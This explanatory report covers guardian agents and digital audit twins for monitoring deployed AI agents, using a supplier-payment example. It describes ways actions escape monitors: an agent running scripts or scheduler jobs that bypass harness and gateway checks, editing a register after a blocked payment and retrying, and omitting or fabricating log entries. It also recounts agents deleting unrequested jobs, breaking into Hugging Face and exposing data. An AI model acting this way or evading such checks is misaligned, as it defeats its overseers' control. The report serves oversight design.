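# Digital audit twins and guardian agents for monitoring deployed AI agents

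## What guardian agents and digital audit twins are

A guardian agent is an AI system that watches other AI systems and can warn about their actions, stop them, or refer them to a person. A digital audit twin is a separate, synchronised model of the decisions an AI system has made, together with the information and permissions behind each one. An auditor can use it to check a decision, run it again, or see what happens under different conditions. Both ideas respond to the fact that businesses now let software act on files, customer records and money in their live systems faster than any human reviewer can follow.

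### How an AI agent works

An AI agent is a language model that is connected to tools and that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A tool here is any function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. A language model by itself only produces text, such as a draft email or a stock recommendation. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, explains that an agent can also send the email or place the trade.

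An agent works in a loop. Someone gives it a goal, and the model forms a plan, often a rough one. The model then issues a tool call, a request to outside software, such as to search a database or make a payment. The software returns a result, and the model reads it and chooses the next step. The loop repeats until the model treats the goal as reached or gets stuck.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example of how this goes wrong, adapted from the AI company's internal incident log. A user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent queried the shared computing cluster, picked the job whose name looked like the closest match, and tried to delete it. Nobody had told it which job to delete, and the one it picked could have belonged to a colleague.

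Each of those steps looks sensible alone. A reviewer can see the fault only by comparing the delete command with what the user said, which requires a trace, the ordered record of an agent's inputs, messages, tool calls and results. The reviewer also needs a policy, the stated rules for judging an action. For example, a rule might allow an agent to delete only jobs the user has named.

How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on its tools. An agent that can only read and reason may mislead its user, but it cannot itself wipe a database. Stein calls the set of actions open to an agent its "action space" and treats it separately from autonomy, which is how far the agent can proceed without asking anyone. Autonomy depends largely on how the agent's owner has configured it.

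The range of actions available to agents has been growing. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, the dominant open standard for connecting agents to outside software. Over those 16 months, action tools, which change something rather than just read or analyse, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Programming still accounts for 90% of downloads, and most action tools serve medium-stakes work such as editing files. Tools for financial transactions are a fast-growing exception. Stein estimated use from downloads and could not see whether agents then called the tools, so the figures show what developers are equipping agents to do rather than what agents do.

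### The limits of human review

The obvious safeguard is to make a person approve each action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long did this by default, prompting the user for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. But people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. An earlier account found that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August 2026.

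A high approval rate doesn't prove much, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests, which is more telling. People are much more inclined to push back on a whole plan than on the latest in a long series of shell commands.

Anthropic also tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) caught it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts.

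These numbers warrant some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, and the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at risk. An engineer protecting her own production database would probably do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the decline during a session, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

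Many users bypass at least some permission prompts before they tire of answering them. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

The alternative is to let the agent act and read the trace afterwards, but the volume of text makes this difficult. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and the research organisation METR investigated independently. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the investigators had to get through about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had used. METR gave much of the reading to AI models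 and spent roughly $400,000 on them.

That case was extreme, but routine use raises similar problems. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) imagine a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities, pull credit histories and flag compliance risks. Storing every model call, reasoning step and tool call becomes impractically expensive, and the data is held by several companies that don't share it. Every alert also needs a reviewer who knows enough about banking to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one. Slow detection can prolong the harm. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it.

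Srikumar and Nguyen advise monitoring agents according to risk, heavily for one that runs compliance checks on loans and lightly for one that summarises meetings. They also respond to the objection that companies should instead restrict agents, by confining them to a closed environment or removing capabilities. They agree that restrictions matter, but argue that relying on them alone means assuming someone can predict the failures. Their advice seems right but incomplete, because a company that follows it still has to decide who or what does the monitoring.

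### The guardian agent

One way to monitor deployed AI agents is to have another AI system watch them. IT Brew credits the term "guardian agent" to Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology. In a press release of 11 June 2025, Gartner (2025) described guardian agents as AI-based technologies that support trustworthy and secure interactions with AI. The description covers systems ranging from assistants that help a user review content to autonomous agents that make and carry out their own plans and can redirect or block another system's actions.

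Gartner, the source of the term "guardian agent", uses it loosely. *Meet Your Guardian Agent Overseeing AI* gives the short definition "AI designed to monitor other AI", but some of its examples don't fit, such as a bank's agent that finds customers a suitable loan and a parent's agent that checks whether a newly licensed teenager has arrived safely.

In a narrower and more useful sense, a guardian agent is an AI system that observes worker agents (the agents doing the task) and may warn, block or escalate. Gartner's categories of reviewers, monitors and protectors fit this definition when what is under review is an agent's action.

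Gartner argued that humans cannot keep up with agents that communicate at what its analyst Avivah Litan called "breakneck speed". Its evidence that guardian agents were needed was weaker. In a webinar poll the month before, 24% of 147 chief information officers and other IT leaders had deployed a few AI agents, 4% had deployed more than a dozen, and half were still researching and experimenting. Gartner also sells advice on this market, and the press release directs clients to its further research on guardian agents. The measurements of human review published in 2026 support automated oversight better than anything in the original announcement.

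Guardian agents add to the logs, dashboards and filters that companies already had. A log records what happened, but someone has to open it and judge the events. A dashboard presents the same data as charts and alerts, which help only if someone is looking. A fixed filter acts without a person, for example by blocking every payment above a certain sum or every command that deletes files, but it takes no account of circumstances its author left out of the rule.

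In another of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of some code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. A filter that forbids deletion would stop this command but also block deletions the user wanted, and a filter that permits deletion would let it through. Whether the command was acceptable depends on what the user meant, and the user may have had only the local copies in mind. Judging it therefore requires interpreting the request, which a guardian agent does with a language model.

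The author of a filter can say in advance exactly what it will block, but nobody can promise that of a language model that interprets what it sees. In practice, guardian agents combine the two. Litan describes them as a mixture of AI-based and deterministic evaluations (a deterministic check always gives the same verdict on the same input), and Gartner lists log review and data filtering among the things they build on. A guardian agent may well contain a filter and read a log, but it also judges a particular action in its context and can act on that verdict while no person is present.

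### The digital audit twin

"Digital audit twin" is not a standardised term and has no known original source. In this report, it means a synchronised model of a worker agent's decisions and their context, kept so that an auditor can check, replay or vary those decisions.

The term "twin" comes from engineering. IBM's *What is the digital twin maturity model?* describes a digital twin as a virtual representation of a physical asset, such as a building or a machine, that uses sensor data to model the asset's condition and behaviour over time. *RAI Digital Twin*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, credits NASA with introducing the idea for laboratory testing. The term is broad even in engineering, as IBM's scale begins with a one-time 3D rendering that need not receive live data.

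A digital twin of an AI agent models the agent's decisions, since there is no physical machine, such as a turbine, to copy. The closest published design is *DNative-Twin* (Pang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which explains the need for it with two purchasing runs that both end in APPROVE and look the same to anyone who checks only the output. In the first run, the agent reads a current alert about the supplier, applies the valid purchasing policy, gets a successful answer from the budget system, and sends its recommendation to an authorised manager. In the second, the alert is out of date, the budget system fails to answer in time, and the approval comes from somebody's informal override.

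Pang and colleagues call the ability to recover the difference "decision reconstructability". Their software links what the agent observed, how it acted and what authorised the result. It copies the relevant state into an isolated environment and reruns the decision there, first under the recorded conditions and then with some changed.

An ordinary log might hold many of the same facts. The open-source project *auditable* distinguishes logs, which show what an agent did, from decision records, which show what each decision relied on. A log of the second purchasing run could contain the budget system's timeout and, some lines later, the approval, with nothing to connect them.

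Several relatives of the idea are in circulation, and the names are a poor guide to what each one does:

- CSIRO's "RAI digital twin" (the letters stand for responsible AI) simulates an AI system before release, and can also assess its decisions during operation using real-time data.
- The "governance twin", which Rohde (2026), in *Delegation Without Living Governance*, proposes, runs beside an AI system, looks for drift in its behaviour and gives people a way to intervene, which makes it closer to a guardian agent than to an audit twin.
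- A "digital shadow", in Dataversity's *Agentic Compliance*, is an oversight function that follows each high-impact agent and checks that it stays within approved limits, so it too is a guardian under another name.
- The "decision twin" of Srivastava and Bunge (2026), in *Digital Twins Are Not Enough. We Need Decision Twins*, preserves the evidence, reasoning and authority behind a decision, whether people or machines gave the advice.

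Financial auditors use the term "digital twin" in yet another way. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Digital Twin kan audit in potentie veranderen* (2026) reports that the accountancy firm BDO and the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam have studied digital twins for audit work in the Netherlands. These twins copy the financial processes of the company under audit and need not involve an AI agent.

Srivastava and Bunge also distinguish an engineering twin, which is useful because it tracks the present, from an audit twin, which must also preserve the information available when a decision was made. Suppose a city finds an error in the drainage map it used during a flood. The city's digital twin needs the corrected map, but the record of the decision must keep the faulty map alongside the correction, as evidence of what officials had in front of them.

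### Two jobs, one record

A guardian agent decides whether an action that is about to happen or is under way should go ahead, and it may have only moments to do so. An audit twin helps people explain or test a decision, for example by examining why an agent approved a purchase and whether it would have done so if the budget system had responded. The twin can take longer, but it can't reverse a payment that has already been made.

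Guardian agents and audit twins both depend on a record of what the monitored agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions during and after execution. It recommends that developers capture inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and traces of the agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. If the record leaves out a web page that the agent read, the guardian has to judge the agent's actions, and the twin has to replay them, without that page.

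*Auditable Agents* (2026) describes more exactly what an audit needs. It represents a defensible verdict as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), where s is the action under audit, c is the context in which it occurred, ν is the finding that the action complied with a stated policy or violated it, r is the component or chain of components responsible, and σ is the guarantee that nobody has tampered with the supporting record. Each term places a separate requirement on the system. For example, a company can't establish ν without a written policy, even if its log is perfect, and it can't establish σ if the log is editable.

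### The example of a supplier payment

As a running example, suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can read the accounts mailbox, look up and change entries in the supplier register, and order bank transfers. Its goal is to pay invoices when they fall due.

An invoice for 4,800 euros arrives from a supplier the company has paid before. According to an email in the supplier's name, the supplier has changed banks and wants this and all later payments to go to a new account. The register still holds the old account number. Company policy requires an employee to confirm any change of bank details with the supplier, using contact details already on file, before money goes to the new account. Nobody has done so yet, and the invoice is due that day.

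## What the monitor can see: recording an agent's actions

A guardian agent can stop the 4,800-euro payment only if it receives the relevant facts. The worker agent reads an email, looks up the supplier in the register, perhaps changes the account number there, and orders a transfer. These steps pass through several layers of software, and a company can place a recorder at any of them. The choice of layer determines which steps the recorder captures and in how much detail.

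### Inside the agent, at the gateway, in the operating system

The most detailed record comes from the agent's harness, the program that feeds messages to the language model and carries out its tool calls. A recorder in the harness captures each tool's name, the exact arguments and the session. In the payment example, it would record the transfer order, the new account number and the email that supplied the number. But it captures only calls that pass through the harness. If the agent writes and runs a script, the recorder logs the launch, but the script can then contact the bank without being logged. Because the harness also writes its own log, an intruder who corrupts the agent may be able to corrupt the log too.

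A gateway is a separate program between the harness and the tools. It records the content of each request that passes through it and can refuse requests. It would receive the order to send 4,800 euros to the new account, but might not receive the email. A harness can start some tools as local programs on the same machine, and if the mailbox tool works that way, its traffic doesn't pass through the gateway. A guardian agent that relied on the gateway would then receive a well-formed payment order with no sign that the account number came from an unconfirmed email.

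The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles requests from programs to open files, start other programs or use the network. A sensor there can record the script's connection to the bank. The entry shows which process contacted which server, but not the amount, the account number or the tool call that led to the connection. The sensor also records activity from unrelated programs on the machine.

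To measure how much each position covers, *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a call to a remote tool, a direct network connection or a job left with the machine's scheduler. It then identifies which paths a control at each position could check. The counts below leave out paths whose outcome depends on how a company has set up its system.

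| Position of the control | Paths it can check, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | Full content of the requests that cross it |
| Gateway that carries all tool traffic | 3 | The same, for local tools too |
| Agent's own software | 5 | Tool name, arguments and, in some designs, the session |
| Operating system kernel | 13, if developers monitor every path | File names, network addresses and process history |

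Five paths bypass every control outside the kernel. One is the scheduler. An agent could schedule a job to send a payment at midnight, when no check in the harness or gateway would apply.

Toyoda and colleagues also tested the analysis on running systems. They used a script instead of a language model, so the agent harness carried out the same 15 actions in every run. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight included direct network connections, new programs and file writes. A separate kernel sensor recorded what happened, and the researchers compared its record with the control's log. Before each run, they checked that the control refused a forbidden action, because a control that was still starting up would appear to have missed everything.

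Permission checks in the harness covered all seven tool calls. Adding a gateway gave the company more detail about those calls, but the other eight actions still went ahead without any policy check.

ActPlane, a kernel control, had almost the opposite result. It missed all seven tool calls but checked seven of the eight other actions, killing one forbidden program as it started. A kernel control can reach tool calls only if its developers have installed a hook, or monitoring point, for the channel the calls use.

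These results suggest that a harness control and ActPlane together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, but they did not test this combination. It could also be difficult to install, because ActPlane loaded on only one of the three kernel versions they tried.

These results don't measure what share of a real agent's activity goes unchecked. The split between seven and eight reflects the test workload, and a harness control would check much more of the activity of an agent that only called tools. The workload also exercised only four of the 15 paths. The evidence for the other 11 is the researchers' analysis, developed partly in discussion with AI models. An action counted as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control allowed it by mistake.

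The basic finding is more reliable, because a control cannot check an action that never reaches it. The researchers classified deployed systems, largely from documentation, and found that most use the designs with narrower coverage.

A company that pays suppliers can partly remedy this without a kernel sensor by letting the agent's machine reach the network only through the gateway. In the tests, this setting stopped both direct network connections, as the kernel sensor confirmed. If only the gateway can reach the bank, the script cannot send its order to the bank directly.

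### Five conditions for a usable record

A recorded action can still be impossible to judge. *Auditable Agents* attaches one condition to each of the five terms of its audit verdict and proposes ways to measure them.

Action recoverability, an auditor's ability to tell what happened, has two measures. Coverage is the number of relevant actions in the record divided by the number that occurred. Fidelity is the average share of the necessary fields that survive for each recorded action. Suppose an auditor needs the time, amount, payee and account number of a transfer, and the log omits the account number. Coverage is 100% and fidelity is 75%, but the account number is the field that matters most here. A company should therefore check which fields are missing as well as how many.

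Lifecycle coverage concerns the phases around an action, such as failed attempts, retries and approvals. For example, a payment check might block a transfer because the new account doesn't match the register. The agent could then edit the register to match the account and try again. A record of only the final transfer would show a payment to the registered account, but not the blocked attempt or the edit.

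The framework measures both the share of phases in the record and the amount of activity in the missing ones, because a missing phase could last one step or a thousand. Even with both measures, if the record contains no approval phase, the auditor may be unable to tell whether nobody approved the payment or nobody recorded the approval.

Policy checkability means that the record contains enough information to apply the rule. The possible results are "comply", "violate" and "undecidable". To apply the company's rule on changed bank details, an auditor needs to know who confirmed the change with the supplier, when, and which telephone number or address they used. If the system has no field for the contact details, the rule is undecidable for every changed account, however many other events the company logs. The framework applies this condition only to rules that software can check mechanically,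 so it would not cover a rule that tells the agent to be wary of suspicious emails.

A recorded approval may also fail to show that an action was authorized. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document after a user confirms the action in its chat window. The firm's policy requires prior permission that names the recipient and the attachment, but the separate server that issues permissions has no matching entry. Zhao treats the email as a violation, provided that the server's log is complete. The confirmation proves only that the chat software recorded an approval under the user's account.

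An employee's click on "OK" in the payment agent's chat window would be equally weak evidence. An approval stating the amount and the new account number, made in a separate system, would be better. Even that would not prove that the employee had contacted the supplier, so the company would also need a record of the contact.

Attribution means tracing an action from the component that carried it out back to the person or system that started it. For example, if an agent shares a company's bank login with the accounts staff, the bank's record of a transfer cannot show which of them ordered it. A separate login for the agent would distinguish its transfers from the staff's, but the company might still need to find out which person or other agent gave the instruction.

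Integrity is the condition that nobody has altered the record without detection. *Auditable Agents* grades it from 0 to 3:

- Level 0 has no protection against alteration.
- Level 1 prevents people from deleting or reordering entries.
- Level 2 links entries with hashes, short digital fingerprints of their contents.
- Level 3 adds digital signatures, which outsiders can verify without relying on the original system.

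All the other conditions depend on the record's integrity, since a detailed record is of little use if somebody could have rewritten it. Under the framework, a run is auditable when its measures reach thresholds that suit the deployment, but there is no guidance on where to set them. A company could satisfy the definition by choosing low thresholds.

### The experiments behind the framework

*Auditable Agents* supports its argument with three sets of experiments, all on tools its own research group developed. In one, a scanner searched the code of six open-source agent projects and returned 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Nearly two-thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the language model.

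This is weak evidence about auditability, because a company can keep an excellent log of what a tool does even if the tool is dangerous because it accepts unchecked input. The count may also include many false alarms. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automated triage classed 615 of 680 findings as likely false alarms. Most of these reflected the trust that OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions. The 617 findings came from other projects, but only 134 of them were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

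The second experiment tested whether checking and recording every tool call would slow an agent down. A program called Aegis intercepted each call, applied a policy and wrote a signed record. The median delay over 1,000 calls was 8.3 milliseconds, negligible beside the seconds a language model can take to respond. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The timing result is more useful here, because blocking 48 chosen attacks doesn't show how well Aegis would handle new ones.

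The last experiment dealt with missing logs. The researchers hid statistical signals in the text that each of several agents produced, then tried to identify from the final text alone which agent had written which part. They attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly in the main tests. When they removed all agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to 21% to 24%, compared with 4% or less for the comparison methods. That might give an investigator a lead, but it's a poor basis for blaming anyone. The method cannot establish whether an action followed policy.

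This work includes no complete audit of one deployed system under all five conditions. The experiments show that some of the parts are practical, and the evidence is strongest for fast recording at the point of action.

### What to write down

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a more concrete format. Each entry records the action the model proposed, the policy check, any human approval, the command that actually ran, its effects, the information the agent had used, the versions of the software involved, and any delegation from another agent.

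In the payment example, separate fields for the proposal and the command help locate the fault. If the model proposed the old account number but the bank received the new one, the fault lies somewhere between them. A log with a single field for the transfer would hide the mismatch.

Structured records are also easier to search. On synthetic data, all the results from querying the structured records for policy checks were relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from ordinary text search.

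Designers disagree about whether to record the model's written reasoning along with its actions. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework from IBM staff, would record the agent's plans, confidence scores and intermediate reasoning, and link them to its actions in a graph. The paper includes a plan for validating the framework but no results. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave raw reasoning out because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and some providers may forbid customers to log it.

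Written reasoning is incomplete evidence because a model can leave out what led to its action. If the payment agent writes that the supplier has confirmed the new account, an auditor still has to find the confirmation. Keeping this reasoning could help an investigator decide where to look, but a company shouldn't use it in place of records from the register or the bank.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

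A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The usual method relies on a hash function, which turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always gives the same string, and a small change to the data gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the new entry, h_(i−1) is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and the two bars mean joining the two values before hashing them. The first entry uses an agreed starting value instead of a previous hash.

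Suppose the payment log has four entries. The agent reads the email (e_1), finds the old account number in the register (e_2), changes the number (e_3) and orders the transfer (e_4). Someone later edits e_3 to look like another lookup. An auditor who recomputes the hash of the edited entry gets a value that doesn't match the stored h_3. If the editor replaces h_3 as well, the mismatch moves to h_4, because h_4 was computed from the original h_3. To hide the change, the editor has to recompute every hash from h_3 onward.

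Someone with full control of the log can change an entry and recompute every later hash, since hash functions are public and fast. The chain will still be consistent, so the change can be detected only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original kept elsewhere. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design that authorises agents from outside the machine they run on, therefore makes the latest hash available for storage in an external system that does not allow changes.

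Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If the editor deletes e_4 and h_4, the first three entries remain a valid chain, and h_3 contains no sign that another entry followed. An outside copy of h_4 would expose the deletion. But if the company last copied a hash at noon and the agent ordered the transfer at 12:05, someone could delete that entry at 12:10 and no outside copy would reveal it. The longer the interval between copies, the more entries someone could delete this way.

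Bindschaedler and colleagues shorten the interval by grouping events into batches and publishing one 32-byte hash per batch on a public blockchain. They put the cost at $2.30 for 100,000 events, with 100 events per batch. Recording added about 48 microseconds per event. They argue that a blockchain is worthwhile mainly when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on a third party they all trust. For an internal audit, a hash chain on storage that can't be rewritten is enough.

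The system detected every edit, deletion, reordering and forked history in the tests, with no false alarms. Detecting these changes only requires comparing hashes, so the result mainly shows that the system was programmed correctly. The system also protects only entries that have already been recorded. An intruder who takes over the machine can write false entries from then on, and the system will chain them in the same way as true ones.

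*aiAuthZ* lets a company delete personal data, such as a supplier's bank details, from an otherwise permanent record. It encrypts the sensitive content and computes the chain from a fingerprint of it, so the company can erase the encrypted content after a set period without breaking the chain. An auditor can then still verify that a decision took place and what the outcome was, but can no longer read the details. The company therefore has to keep those details for as long as someone might dispute a payment.

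### Events that never reach the log

An outside copy of the last hash cannot reveal an event that was never recorded. If the agent orders a transfer through a path that bypasses the recorder, the transfer is missing from the hash chain, but the chain is still valid. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as something their recorder does not aim to provide. Even the highest integrity level in *Auditable Agents* protects only the entries that exist.

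Zhao gives a short proof that signing cannot fix the problem. Zhao compares two versions of the same month. In the first, the agent makes three payments to changed accounts, all confirmed. In the second, it also makes a fourth, unconfirmed payment and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so any method that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. If it certified that every payment was confirmed, it would be wrong about the second version.

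The solution is a second record that the agent does not write. For payments, the company already has one in its bank statement. Accountants would compare the statement with the agent's log, looking for transfers without a log entry and log entries without a transfer. Other actions may have no such record, so the company has to create one, for example by sending all outgoing email through a gateway that keeps its own log.

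Zhao reports an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's harness kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The number is small, but the result for omissions is what we would expect from the proof. The hash chain misses fabrications for a similar reason, since a false entry written by the harness gets a valid hash like any other.

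A second record also makes a company's claims easier to disprove than to support. Suppose a company claims that an employee confirmed every account change. A single transfer to a changed account refutes this if a complete log of confirmations has no matching entry. Supporting the claim requires a record that no transfer can bypass and a matching confirmation for every transfer to a changed account.

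Sometimes the second record reveals a discrepancy that the auditor cannot resolve. In Zhao's hypothetical case, the agent's signed log contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The fourth may have come from the agent or from a person who shared the account.

Investigators had plenty of evidence for reconstructing the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. By Hall and Thompson's account, METR had both the agents' transcripts and fragments of the message board they had used. Each transcript covers one agent's activity, so a shared board can help investigators connect several agents. Investigators still have to match the transcripts to the board, and in a case that large, most of the matching has to be automatic. Companies can prepare by putting the same identifier on an action in every system it passes through. Without a shared identifier, even a payment log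 and a bank statement can be hard to match when two transfers have the same amount and date.

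## How a digital audit twin copies and replays decisions

Suppose the payment agent sends the 4,800 euros to the new account, and three weeks later the supplier asks why it hasn't been paid. The log lists the email, the register lookup, the change to the register and the transfer. From the log alone, the company can't tell whether the agent would have paid the old account if the email hadn't mentioned a new one, or whether an employee's confirmation would have made any difference. To find out, somebody has to rerun the decision under controlled conditions, which is the purpose of an audit twin.

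In DNative-Twin, the design by Pang and colleagues, that work begins with a detailed record of the original decision.

### Capturing the decision

The twin starts with the state, meaning everything that could have changed what the agent should have done. Pang and colleagues divide the state into seven parts, which would look like this for the payment:

- the object of the decision (the invoice for 4,800 euros)
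- the knowledge in use, with its version (the email, and the register entry that still held the old account number)
- the policies and grants of authority (the rule on changed bank details, and the agent's permission to pay invoices)
- the tools and their condition (the mailbox, the register and the bank connection, and whether each one responded)
- the people or systems with authority (the employees who may confirm a change)
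- the agents and their skills (the payment agent)
- the outcomes (the transfer and, later, the supplier's complaint)

The twin stores all this as a graph, a network of points joined by labelled links. The transfer links back to the tool call that triggered it, and the tool call links back to the email that supplied the account number. An auditor can follow these links from the transfer back to the email. The graph covers a single decision, so it leaves out records that only share a case number with it, such as a routine reminder about the same invoice.

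The agent's recommendation and the act that carries it out are separate points in the graph, even if software performs both. The act requires a grant of authority that was valid at the time and applied to the case. The payment agent's permission to pay invoices may be valid, because nobody has revoked it, but not apply to an account number that no employee has confirmed. The transfer would still pass a check that covered only whether the agent had permission to make payments.

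Pang and colleagues call a decision reconstructable if it meets three conditions. The links must lead from the action back to every required kind of evidence and authority. The record must contain the outcome or mark it as pending. The decision must satisfy every declared constraint, for example on timing or policy version.

The 4,800-euro transfer fails because the graph contains no confirmation. This could be a "capture failure", where the record lacks something that happened, such as an unlogged phone call to the supplier, or a "mechanism failure", where the agent broke a rule. The graph looks the same in both cases, so the company would have to ask its staff which one occurred.

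### Replaying it in isolation

Next, the twin copies the state into an environment that has no connection to the real bank. The copy doesn't have to be identical. For instance, a company can replace real account numbers with stand-in codes, as long as the old and new accounts get different codes. But the design requires a written statement of which data the twin copies, how fresh they are, how it has transformed them and how it marks failed updates.

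The copy must also match the conditions at the time of the decision, so the twin needs the register entry from before the agent edited it. The agent entered the new account number before it paid. If the twin replayed the decision with today's register, the email and the register would agree, and the twin would have no reason to hesitate.

A "replay contract" fixes this and the other conditions:

C = (b, t_cut, K, P, A, T, H, Θ, Ω)

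Here b is the decision and t_cut is the time after which the twin ignores new information. K, P and H are the knowledge, the policies and the people with authority. A, T and Θ determine how the agent runs, including its tools and settings, and Ω is the environment. If the auditor can't hold one of these fixed, or must replace it, the twin records it as a possible reason for any difference that appears later.

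Tools are the hardest part to reproduce, because a replay that used the real bank connection would pay the invoice a second time. The design offers three ways to handle a tool call:

| Replay mode | In the payment example | What the auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the recorded response | The register returns the old account number, as it did on the day | Whether the agent decides the same way when it sees the same data |
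| Query a read-only copy | The register returns whatever the latest copy holds | How the agent would decide with current data |
| Use a stub, a stand-in that returns a chosen result | The bank connection returns "accepted" or "timed out" and moves no money | How the agent handles that result |

The twin then lists the differences between the replay and the original run. Many will be harmless. For example, the agent might look up the register before it reads the email, but the decision would still rest on the same evidence. Pang and colleagues treat two runs as equivalent if, among other things, they have the same required evidence, applicable policies and path of authority. By the same standard, two runs that both approve a purchase are materially different if one skipped a required review.

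Each difference gets one of four labels. "Benign" means the runs are equivalent, "material" means something relevant to the rules has changed, and "critical" means a mandatory requirement, such as a review, has been broken. "Unresolved" means the evidence doesn't support a verdict. The original run is only a reference point, since it may well be the run that went wrong.

### Changing one condition

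The auditor first replays the decision unmodified as a baseline. If the agent again pays the new account, the auditor removes only the altered bank details from the email and replays the decision. If the agent now pays the old account and doesn't touch the register, and the result holds up when the test is repeated, the auditor can conclude that the payment to the new account depended on those details.

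This result would be expected, so a second variation is more useful. The auditor restores the bank details and adds a record that an employee has confirmed them with the supplier. A sound agent would pay the new account in this version and hold the payment in the original. If the agent pays in both, confirmation doesn't affect its decision, and the company can expect it to pay in response to the next fraudulent email too.

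Pang and colleagues work through a similar case, an invented purchase request. In the baseline, the agent recommends approval and a manager approves. When they add an alert about the supplier's region, the agent escalates the request instead, because the alert triggers an escalation rule already in the purchasing policy. They then remove the manager's authority, and the request gets stuck because the process has no alternative approver. Their revised version adds an alternative approver, and the twin runs that version through all the scenarios before anyone may release it.

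### Tests on public logs and injected faults

The researchers first tested whether their software could build these graphs from real business records, using three public logs: a purchasing log, 5,000 travel-permit cases from the 2020 edition of a process-analysis contest, and a sample of 5,000 cases from the 2019 edition. The travel cases produced 225,290 points and 349,116 links. In the purchasing log, all 3,371 commitments that the software could evaluate kept the recommendation separate from the action and could be traced to the required evidence and authority. The software processed the 5,000 travel cases in a median of 8.9 seconds, so graph processing is not a serious obstacle.

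However, these logs contain no language-model prompts, grants of authority or machine-readable rules about when a policy applies, so the researchers added such fields themselves. When they removed their added policy layer from the travel cases, the share of decisions that passed the policy-tracing check fell from 100% to zero. The same happened to human approvals when the researchers left staff identities unresolved. The software can evidently build a graph at this scale, but a company's ordinary business logs probably lack much of what a twin needs.

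In a second group of tests, the researchers applied changes to a decision in seven constructed cases. Of these changes, 42 mattered and 27 didn't. The detector caught 36 of the 42 and raised no alarm over the other 27. It missed six because the researchers had set it to react at 55,000 when the true limit was 50,000, and each of the six changes moved an amount from 50,000 to 50,001. Missing such small overruns is a problem in a payment system, where people who want to avoid scrutiny have good reason to stay close to a limit.

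In the most informative test, the researchers introduced 40 tool timeouts that the graph did not represent. A detector that used only the graph therefore labelled all of them benign.

A follow-up controlled experiment tested how much extra information a detector needs. It combined 30 travel cases, held out from earlier work, with 11 scenarios. One scenario required an approved request above 50,000, which none of the cases had, so its 30 combinations were excluded. Of the remaining 300, 180 were benign, 30 were material and 90 were unresolved.

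For the 90 unresolved instances, "unresolved" was the correct answer, because the evidence did not allow a verdict and a person should have taken a look. Recall here means the share of those 90 that the system labelled correctly:

| Information available | Unresolved instances recognised | Recall | Wrongly labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 0 of 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Graph and tool state from the replay contract | 60 of 90 | 0.667 | 30 |
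| Graph, tool state and verification results | 90 of 90 | 1.0 | 0 |

The first row shows a worrying risk of building a twin from a graph alone. Such a twin would have given the auditor unfounded reassurance about all 90 differences that it could not judge.

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks because the researchers injected the verification results (whether a signature check had succeeded) along with the faults. The experiment therefore measures how much those results help, but a company would still have to obtain them. The 300 instances also included no critical ones, because the researchers dropped the scenario that would have supplied them. As a result, the experiment did not test the kind of case that matters most to the company in the payment example, a transfer that goes ahead without a mandatory confirmation.

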